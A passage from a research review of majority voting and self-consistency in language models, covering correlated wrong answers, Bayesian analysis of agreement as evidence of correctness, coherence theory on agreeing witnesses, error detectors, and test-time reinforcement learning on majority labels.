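Zhang and colleagues confirmed by simulation that ratios slightly above 1 result from estimating each preference from few runs. A fixed preference therefore explains essentially all of the wrong agreement in the open-weight models. It explains most of it in the GPT-4.1 family, though less on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy does not account for the difference between the two groups. The largest Qwen model got 22% of single AIME samples right, within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12–38%, and its ratio was still 1.04.

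But the two groups also differed in how the samples were collected. The GPT-4.1 data, which Ding had released with *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), came from 53 members of a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight samples themselves, using a single fixed procedure. We therefore cannot tell whether the lower ratios are due to the GPT-4.1 models or the mixture of prompts.

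The prompts seem the more likely explanation. Conditional independence holds only for a fixed prompt, and different prompts can lead a model to prefer different wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest ratio on each benchmark, and its data had about seven runs per question instead of two or three. We would expect a lower ratio if pooling more people's prompts blurred the estimated preference. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between runs in the simulation, the simulated answers agreed even more on AIME than the real ones. Variation between runs could therefore account for the gap, although this does not prove that it did. Running GPT-4.1 with a single prompt would test this explanation.

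### Why a model prefers one wrong answer

A coverage ratio of 1 shows that a stable preference is enough to explain the agreement, but not where the preference comes from. One common explanation, plausible for factual questions, is that the training data contains popular misconceptions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three more samples for each of a set of wrong answers to trivia questions. All three repeated the mistake in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for Claude Sonnet. The repeated mistakes included a wrong name for a boxer and a wrong origin for an early ambulance.

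Such cases show that errors repeat, but they don't show that training data caused them. Ding notes that flawed test questions could also explain errors shared between models. For example, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models all gave an energy per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity per gram. None of these studies tested the misconception theory by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular false claim in their data and comparing the answers.

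An experiment supports answer position as a cause of shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Ali gave 24 models 500 questions in four versions, moving the options to different letters each time. A model that lacks knowledge should miss the same questions in every version, whereas a model that prefers a letter should keep favoring it when the options move. In its original-order replies, Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" 81% of the time, and when the correct answer was at another letter it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct answer and hardly depended on the question's content.

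But that pattern came largely from this one small model, and Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate at every letter. Ding also found an effect of position in larger models by shuffling the options. Position cannot explain why wrong answers coincide on open-ended mathematics problems, which have no options. Althoubi argues that it cannot explain the effect of reasoning on multiple-choice questions either, because the weights and prompt were the same in both modes. This argument is not quite conclusive, since a model might default to one letter more often after a long chain of reasoning. Rotating the options in both modes would settle this.

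Althoubi's experiment supports the view that written reasoning is itself a cause, but it does not show how reasoning has this effect. Reasoning may correct random slips in calculation, which lead to different wrong answers, but leave misunderstandings of the question, which tend to lead to the same one.

Another proposed cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. This can narrow the range of answers it gives. The theoretical case is clearest when the majority answer is rewarded. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

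*JURY-RL* (2026) analyses this for GRPO, a common training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 90% of a group gives the winning answer, each of those answers gets a score of +0.33 and each of the others gets −3. At 99%, the scores are +0.10 and −9.9. A rare correct answer therefore gets a larger penalty as the wrong consensus grows.

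This argument does not directly apply to most reinforcement learning for reasoning, because that training rewards answers that match a known solution. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites work suggesting that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen what a model already does. According to Althoubi, Saha and colleagues found that training with verified rewards narrowed the range of ways a model continued its reasoning, but they studied only correct solutions. Althoubi's comparison cannot test the theory, because the weights had the same training in both modes. Direct evidence would require measuring how often a model's wrong answers coincide before and after reinforcement learning, using the same questions and prompt.

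## Agreement as evidence that an answer is correct

Even when 45 of 50 samples give the same answer, that answer can be wrong. Agreement is evidence that the majority answer is right only to the extent that it is more common when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions many times, and the majority answer is right for 60 of them. Agreement on a question counts as high if at least 80% of the answers match. If 90% of the right majority answers have high agreement, the strength of high agreement as evidence of correctness depends on how many of the 40 wrong ones also have it.

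| Wrong majority answers with high agreement | High-agreement answers that are right | Low-agreement answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 of 66 (82%) | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| 80% | 54 of 86 (63%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| 90% | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

High agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 82% in the first row, but only to 63% in the second, and it makes no difference in the third. Right answers show high agreement equally often in all three rows.

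Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after seeing high agreement = odds before × (share of right answers with high agreement / share of wrong answers with high agreement)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. In the first row, the odds before are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds after are 4.5, a probability of 82%. In the second row, the ratio is only 1.125. We need a set of similar questions with known answers to estimate this ratio, and can't get it by drawing more samples on one question.

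### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses instead of samples. In a 1946 book, C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He held that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if it was improbable to begin with and each report supports it only slightly.

The arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose a story has a 1% chance of being true, and each witness is three times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to 3%. Each further independent witness triples the odds, so five witnesses raise the probability to 71% and seven to 96%.

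Lewis required each witness to have at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour, who held that beliefs are justified by fitting together, replied in 1985 that the witnesses only had to be independent, because only the truth of the story could explain why so many of them agreed. Michael Huemer answered him in 1997 with a theorem that Poston (2021) sets out in *Coherence & Confirmation*. If a witness is equally likely to tell the story whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 for each witness leaves them unchanged. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) extended the proof to witnesses who report different parts of a story.

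Poston accepts the theorem but disputes the lesson drawn from it. He once saw an odd shadow in his small son's room, and later heard first his son and then his daughter say something about a snake, apparently in play. He suspected a snake only after he put the three events together, and a search then revealed one. He concludes that people may recognize a report's relevance only after noticing that it fits with others. This plausibly explains how people change their minds, but it still requires the reports to have been connected with the truth all along.

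The other condition is independence, which Olsson defines as each report being directly influenced only by the fact it reports. Once we know whether the story is true, hearing one witness should not change what we expect the next to say. Without this condition, as Lewis remarked, unreliable witnesses could help establish the truth by meeting beforehand to make their stories match. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, note that we cannot distinguish sources acting in unison from a single source.

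Repeated samples from one model are not independent given only the correct answer. They are independent once we fix the model, prompt and question as well as the correct answer. If we know that 12 is wrong and the first sample gives 12, the second becomes more likely to give 12 too. This changes how much agreement should raise our confidence. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer to a question. If ten independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, all say yes, the probability that yes is correct is 98%. If the answers instead come from one model that always answers 60% of such questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, ten yes samples raise the probability only to 60%, the same as one sample would.

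Agreement can still be informative when reports are not independent. According to a review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, two reports can jointly confirm a story that neither confirms alone, if they support each other more strongly when the story is true. Suppose two witnesses each tell a story half the time, whether or not it is true. If it is true, they always tell it or omit it together, and if it is false, each tells it independently of the other. The probability that both tell it is then 0.5 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false, so hearing it from both doubles the odds that it is true.

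The reviewer doubts that a philosopher could justify this assumption about our beliefs in general. Wang and colleagues justified majority voting for language models with a similar hypothesis, that correct chains of reasoning agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. The version for language models can be tested on questions with known answers, unlike the philosophical one.

### Comparing degrees of agreement

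It seems natural that, other things being equal, a story that hangs together better deserves more confidence. Bovens and Hartmann prove that no ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee this, even with independent and equally reliable sources. Suppose two sources each report one claim. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the prior probabilities that neither, one or both of the claims are false. Let x be the chance that a source reports its claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. After both reports, the probability that both claims are true is

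a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²)

| Prior chance that both, one or neither are true | Reliable sources (x = 0.1) | Less reliable sources (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 74% | 35% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 85% | 29% |

The second pair of claims is more believable than the first when the sources are reliable, but the first is more believable when they are less reliable. So whichever pair we call more coherent, it deserves less confidence than the other at some level of reliability.

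The first pair's higher prior probability might explain this result, and the principle does hold for pairs with equal priors. But Bovens and Hartmann find the same reversal in sets of three claims, even when the priors are equal. They think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece instead defends Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If those separate probabilities stay fixed, more coherence on this measure means a higher probability of truth. Olsson objects that they should not be held fixed because they are not independent of coherence, and the reviewer answers him with a counterexample.

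These results concern sets of different claims, so they do not rule out a useful measure of how often samples repeat one answer. But how much trust agreement deserves still depends on reliability, so 80 per cent agreement can deserve more trust in one model than in another, or on one kind of question than on another. It also depends on the number of reports. In an example from Olsson, two people say that a die showed a one. In another case, 99 people say so and a hundredth says that it showed a one or a two. The agreement is less perfect in the second case, but the evidence is much stronger if the witnesses are independent.

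### Evidence that agreement tracks correctness

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested three versions of the idea that right answers resemble one another:

- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
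- A correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Only the third version is directly useful without an answer key. To test it, they scored the similarity of every pair of answers to a question from 0 to 1, then compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, either on single questions or on groups of questions. The hypothesis held widely, though to different degrees, across eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and writing database queries. Confidence scores based on the third version could also outperform the closest existing methods.

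Support for the hypothesis over a whole dataset is weak evidence that it holds for a single question, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If a question has only two distinct answers, and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the third version of the hypothesis is true exactly when the correct answer is the more frequent one. If every sample is wrong, there is no correct answer to compare. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency across questions, and the exceptions are questions where the samples agree on a wrong answer.

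*Semantic entropy* is a widely used way to turn agreement into a score when the answers are free text. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. A second model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If a share pₖ of the samples falls in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

If ten samples form groups of seven, two and one, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed. A high value is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

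*HalluScan* also treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, but the method was meant for a narrower purpose. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who presented the method in *Nature* in 2024, intended it to detect "confabulations", meaning answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect. Arbitrary answers change from sample to sample, which raises entropy, but a mistake that the model repeats in every sample has low entropy too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however one phrases the question.

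Agreement between runs is also evidence of correctness for agents, which take several steps and use tools before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta (2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The models could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer, and each model attempted every question ten times. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where their ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where the runs used four or more.

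Much of this gap comes from difficulty, since models tend to act consistently and answer correctly on easy questions. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty, the association between consistency and correctness remained for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if difficulty explains the whole association, consistency can help users decide which answers to trust, because they usually do not know which questions are hard.

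In the same study, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed on the final answer raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Agreement also predicted failures better than the model's stated confidence did. The exception was Gemini, whose unanimous answers were right only 73.4% of the time, against 72.2% for a single run. For Gemini, the number of different action sequences across runs was more informative than agreement on the final answer, and it separated right from wrong answers better than it did for any other model.

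Filtering does not remove answers that are consistently wrong. Aman Mehta counted such answers on 5.5–10% of the tasks, and they made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the apparent cases were grading mistakes, in which a correct answer was marked wrong for a slight difference in form, such as "and" in place of an ampersand.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

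Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 responses had the same meaning, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Unanimous answers can still become more trustworthy as models grow. Suppose a small model gives unanimous answers to 50 questions, 40 right and 10 wrong, and a large model gives unanimous answers to 80, 70 right and 10 wrong. The chance that a unanimous answer is right rises from 80% to 87.5%. But unanimous mistakes make up a larger share of the larger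 models' errors, so checking for disagreement catches a smaller share of those errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models. The score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers all four models and both sets of questions.

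| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

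Semantic entropy does poorly largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. All the samples for such an error fall in one group, so its entropy is zero or close to it, and no correct answer can have much less. If 20% of the correct answers show some disagreement and the rest tie with the errors at zero, the expected score is 0.40. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that they will do poorly. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors resemble correct answers in more than just consistency.

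In the method in the last row, the second model reads the first model's answer, and another classifier is trained on the second model's internal activity. This helped because the two models often made different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. For one 7-billion-parameter model, adding a 3-billion-parameter reader raised the score on science questions from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter reader raised it to 0.879. Both classifiers need training examples with known answers, so they use information that repeated sampling does not provide.

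### High agreement in GPT-4.1

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* measured how well agreement works as a confidence score on hard questions from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and the mathematics benchmark AIME. It used 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, with 50 per question in each run.

Ding analysed 12 groups of runs, six on each benchmark. Some groups repeated the same model and prompt style with different people. In all 12, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher. The rank correlations between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation. They were higher on AIME, where wrong answers can scatter over a thousand numbers, than on GPQA. The highest correlations are less weak than they look, because correctness takes only two values. Even if agreement perfectly separated right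 answers from wrong ones, the correlation would be about 0.87 on an evenly split set.

GPT-4.1 on GPQA had the lowest correlation and the highest agreement of any group. At least 80% of the samples matched on 77% of the entries (an entry is one person's run on one question), and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. These figures imply that 83% of the right majority answers and 71% of the wrong ones had high agreement, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

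The next table gives the same calculation for other results from Ding and for Aman Mehta's agents. High agreement means that at least 80% of 50 samples match on GPQA and that all three runs match for the agents, so the two halves of the table are only roughly comparable.

| Model and task | Majority answers that are right | Right when agreement is high | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
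| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, agent | 72% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 82% | 88% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, agent | 80% | 88% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, agent | 76% | 87% | 2.2 |

The likelihood ratios in the two studies cover nearly the same range, although the studies seem to support opposite conclusions. The agents' unanimous answers were right more often mainly because the agents were right more often overall.

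Ding tested GPT-4.1 only with prompts that did not ask for written reasoning. When mini wrote out its reasoning, the error rate among its high-agreement GPQA answers fell from 39% to 28%. The study included no GPT models trained to reason, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 48% error rate should not be applied to current models.

Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on newer models, drawing ten samples from each of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, the error rate among high-agreement answers was 20%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few questions.

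Part of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. Ding put 48 questions to GPT-4.1 and mini in the original order and in two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The majority chose the same option text in all three orders on 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose "D" only about 15% of the time, whatever text it labelled. The confidence intervals for the drops in accuracy overlap, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) also reports that GPQA scores depend on option order, and therefore averages over ten orders. When fifty samples in one order agree, the agreement may partly reflect a stable preference for a letter, which sampling over several orders would reveal.

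Many errors also recurred across prompts. Each person who ran the GPQA questions used their own prompt, yet GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person on 28% of the questions. Ding suspects, however, that a few questions have a wrong answer key.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for deciding when to consult a stronger model. In a simulation, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. Passing the questions on which mini's answers showed low agreement to GPT-4.1 would not have helped, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on this test.

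### Agreement on answers and the soundness of reasons

A majority vote counts only the final answers, so ten samples count as agreeing even if they give ten different reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each, and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

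Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test, and models that repeated an answer more consistently tended to score lower on it (a correlation of −0.47 over 900 pairs of model and question). Correct answers also scored lower than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model may repeat an answer because it relies on a stable shortcut, and then cite reasons that did not affect the answer.

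This is possible, but the negative correlation would probably appear even if deleting a concept had no effect. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will give a different one by chance on 5% of new attempts, compared with 40% for a model that gives its usual answer 60% of the time. The less consistent model therefore gets a higher faithfulness score even if it relies on its reasons no more than the other does. Asking the unaltered question again and subtracting how often the answer changes would correct for this, but the study reports no such control. The test also penalizes well-supported answers. A doctor with five findings that all point to one diagnosis would not abandon it after losing one.

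The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Differences in wording, rather than different reasons for the answer, may account for much of this gap, since repeated runs of a single model also shared only 3–14% of their concepts.

Deep Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used another test on 100 school mathematics problems, which counts reasoning as faithful if the model gives a different answer when told to skip the reasoning. With five samples instead of one, the majority answers of GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90% correct, while the faithfulness of its reasoning hardly changed. The faithfulness score of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.27 to 0.89, then fell to 0.66 with 20 samples. This rise is hard to believe, because the score is an average over separate chains of reasoning,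 and the number of chains in the vote doesn't affect how the model produces each one. A fault in extracting or comparing the answers more likely explains it. The test is also less reliable on easy problems, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out the reasoning may still describe a correct method for it.

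## Experiments on voting among one model's answers

Voting improves accuracy on a set of questions only if the model's most likely answers are right often enough, which has to be measured. The first experiments found large gains, mostly in arithmetic. Later work on harder questions and longer texts found smaller gains, no gain, or losses. Training a model to agree with its own majority answer can raise accuracy a great deal at first and then make it collapse.

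### Early gains in arithmetic, common sense and factual recall

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested majority voting on twelve tasks and four models, one of them in two versions. They compared a vote among 40 sampled answers with the single answer each model gave at temperature zero. The table shows the results for three models on five tasks.

| Task | LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | PaLM, 540 billion | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) |
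|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 17.1% → 27.7% | 56.5% → 74.4% | 60.1% → 78.0% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 17.7% → 26.8% | 35.8% → 48.3% | 39.8% → 52.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 65.4% → 67.8% | 75.3% → 81.6% | 73.4% → 79.8% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 57.9% → 63.1% | 79.0% → 80.7% | 79.0% → 81.5% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 8.2% → 8.2% | 65.8% → 70.8% | 70.4% → 73.4% |

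Accuracy rose in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and task. It did not change in the other two, both on the letter task, where LaMDA stayed at 8.2% and UL2, the smallest model, stayed at zero. UL2 also gained almost nothing on a yes-or-no task about coin flips (50.4% to 50.5%), as one would expect if it was guessing.

Voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors on the math problems in GSM8K but only 8% on the commonsense questions in CommonsenseQA. This fits the idea that wrong answers to math problems are spread over many numbers, while wrong answers to commonsense questions tend to be the same plausible option. But the number of possible answers cannot fully explain the difference, because voting also removed about a quarter of PaLM's errors on yes-or-no questions.

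Voting was less obviously useful for recalling facts, because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer in arithmetic, but a model either recalls a name or does not. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, split the MMLU benchmark into questions that need symbolic reasoning and questions that need recall. They checked that models behaved on the two parts much as they do on GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions, respectively. Written reasoning mainly helped with the symbolic part, but voting raised accuracy on both. With voting, GPT-4o reached 89% on MMLU, the best result published for that model.

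GPT-4o gets nearly nine in ten questions right on this test, so the right option is usually its most likely answer. A vote can therefore help even when there aren't many ways to reach the right answer.

### Many small losses and fewer large gains on hard science questions

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, is a harder test. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, posted in August 2026 and revised since, Utkarsh Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models at temperature 0.7. Bahuguna explored 47 of the questions first, then registered four hypotheses with fixed thresholds before analysing the other 151. All four met their thresholds, including the main hypothesis that voting would make a right answer less likely on at least a third of the questions.

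| All 198 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised average accuracy, because the gains were larger than the losses. For Qwen, 112 questions lost accuracy and 86 did not. If the losses averaged 10 points, the other 86 questions must have gained about 19 points on average to produce the overall rise of 2.7 points.

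With four options, a vote can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. A wrong option can beat the right one only if the right one has a probability below one half, so a very large vote can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. The right option can be the most likely with a probability barely above one quarter, in which case a very large vote raises accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest gain and the largest loss in the table are close to these limits.

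The finding that voting harmed 56.6% of questions shows little more than that the vote was wrong on most of the test. A large vote must reduce accuracy on any question where the model's most common answer is wrong but some of its answers are right. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 of the 198 questions. In a second set of 64 samples per question from the same model, there were 10 questions where none of the samples was correct, so voting could not reduce accuracy on them. That leaves about 115 questions on which voting would be expected to reduce accuracy, and the study counted 112. For the same reason, the threshold of one third was easy to pass for any model that does badly on GPQA but is sometimes right.

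Qwen's average gain from voting came entirely from the 47 exploratory questions, which happened to be easier. The published figures imply that voting raised accuracy on those questions from about 42% to 53%. On the 151 held-out questions, accuracy was 31.82% for one sample and 31.79% for the vote. Voting raised Llama's accuracy on the held-out questions from 25.2% to 30.5%, but the starting accuracy was at the level of random guessing.

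### Attempts to choose which questions to vote on

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, a user would like to know in advance which are which, and the obvious clue is how much the model's answers agree.

| Share of samples giving the majority answer | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
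| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Bahuguna's conclusion that agreement does not track correctness is too strong for Qwen. High agreement occurred on 42% of the questions Qwen's vote got right and 22% of those it got wrong. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which is as good as most of the ratios found for larger models. For Llama the ratio is about 0.9, so agreement did not help identify correct answers. The dip in Llama's accuracy at the highest level of agreement is based on only 35 questions and could easily be due to chance.

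Bahuguna then tried two rules, or "gates", for deciding when to vote. The agreement gate draws eight samples, returns their majority answer if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below voting on everything, but used about a third fewer samples. Bahuguna doesn't explain the result, but the gate's design suggests a reason. When six of eight samples agree, their answer is nearly always the one that 64 samples would choose, so stopping early rarely changes the answer, whether it is right or wrong. To raise accuracy, a gate has to return a different answer when the most common one is wrong.

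A second gate returned the majority answer from four samples if the model's average confidence across the tokens it wrote was high. This also made almost no difference, partly because the answer is a single token in a text of about 600, so the average mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

Bahuguna next looked at the answer token alone and found that it shows almost no uncertainty. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority on their question, the model typically favoured the letter it chose over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across the benchmark, very high confidence was somewhat more common in right samples than in wrong ones (82% against 76%). But Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong samples on the same question, which is the comparison relevant to voting.

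Someone with the answer key could improve accuracy by choosing, for each question, whether to use one sample or a large vote. Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy, far more than either gate added.

### Long documents

Samples can also share errors because of where information appears in a text. Language models often overlook passages in the middle of a long document, and they tend to do so on every reading. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested how this affects methods that combine samples. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven tasks involved summarizing long texts or answering questions about them, and the average text length ranged from about 3,600 to 18,400 words across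 tasks. For each item, they drew eight samples at temperature 1 and compared the combined result with the model's answer at temperature zero.

Combining samples significantly improved results for only three of the 56 pairs of model and task, and often made them worse. On questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B's score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 47.1 to 32.0. Byerly and Khashabi attribute the drop to the model following instructions poorly.

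However, only one of the seven tasks, QuALITY, used a majority vote. It consists of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Most models' scores on it changed by about a point or less (Llama-3.3-70B went from 87.3% to 87.0%), but Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4 and 8 points. The other tasks had free-text outputs, so GPT-4o read the eight samples and picked the best. A bad pick by GPT-4o would look like a failure of combining answers.

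The comparison also mixes the effect of voting with the effect of temperature. The samples were drawn at temperature 1 and the baseline at temperature zero, so some of the loss may come from worse samples. Comparing the vote with single samples at temperature 1 would separate the two effects.

To study the effect of position directly, Byerly and Khashabi gave models 2,655 questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 documents, and placed the one document that held the answer at the beginning, middle or end. When models had to answer the question, they did best with that document at the beginning or end. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 15 points lower when it was in the middle. When models only had to name the right document, accuracy fell steadily as the document moved later. With the document at the end of 30, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases, so no method of choosing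 among them could have given a correct answer in those cases.

Several changes failed to remove the pattern:

- Putting the question before the documents, after them, or both changed overall accuracy but not the decline with position.
- Going from 8 to 16 samples added less than one point on question answering and lowered accuracy on finding the document.
- Temperatures of 0.2 and 1.8 shifted the general level of accuracy and left the effect of position in place.

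These results are good evidence that samples share positional errors, but weaker evidence that combining samples amplifies them. On the document-finding task, combining samples lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by 20–25%, with the largest loss when the right document came early. But the models did best on their own in those cases, so a true majority vote should have done the least harm there. GPT-4o's selections or the higher temperature seem at least as likely to have caused the loss as amplification of shared errors.

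### Rewarding a model for agreeing with its majority

In all the experiments so far, the model stays the same and only the choice among its answers changes. A vote can also serve as a training signal. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally rewards answers that match a known solution. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known solution with the majority answer, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning:

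1. Draw 64 samples on a problem.
2. Treat the most frequent answer as if it were correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded samples more likely, then repeat with the adjusted model.

They trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, separately for each benchmark. The figures are the accuracies of single samples before and after training.

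| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 26.9% → 46.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% → 27.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

After training, single samples were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On AMC, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored more than 20 points higher than its original vote. If training only made the most common answer to each problem more likely, single samples could at best match that vote. But what a model learns on one problem can also change its most common answer on another, so later votes are more accurate than earlier ones.

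Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 but 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut the average length of its responses from 2,339 tokens to 624. The model may already have been able to solve many of these problems but failed to finish its responses properly.

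Surprisingly, training worked on AIME, where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call lucky hits, which are rewards that are right even though the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten samples, three say 15, one says 12 and the other six each give a different wrong number. The vote picks 15 as the label. The six scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so six of the ten rewards are right. On AIME, 92% of the rewards were right at the start.

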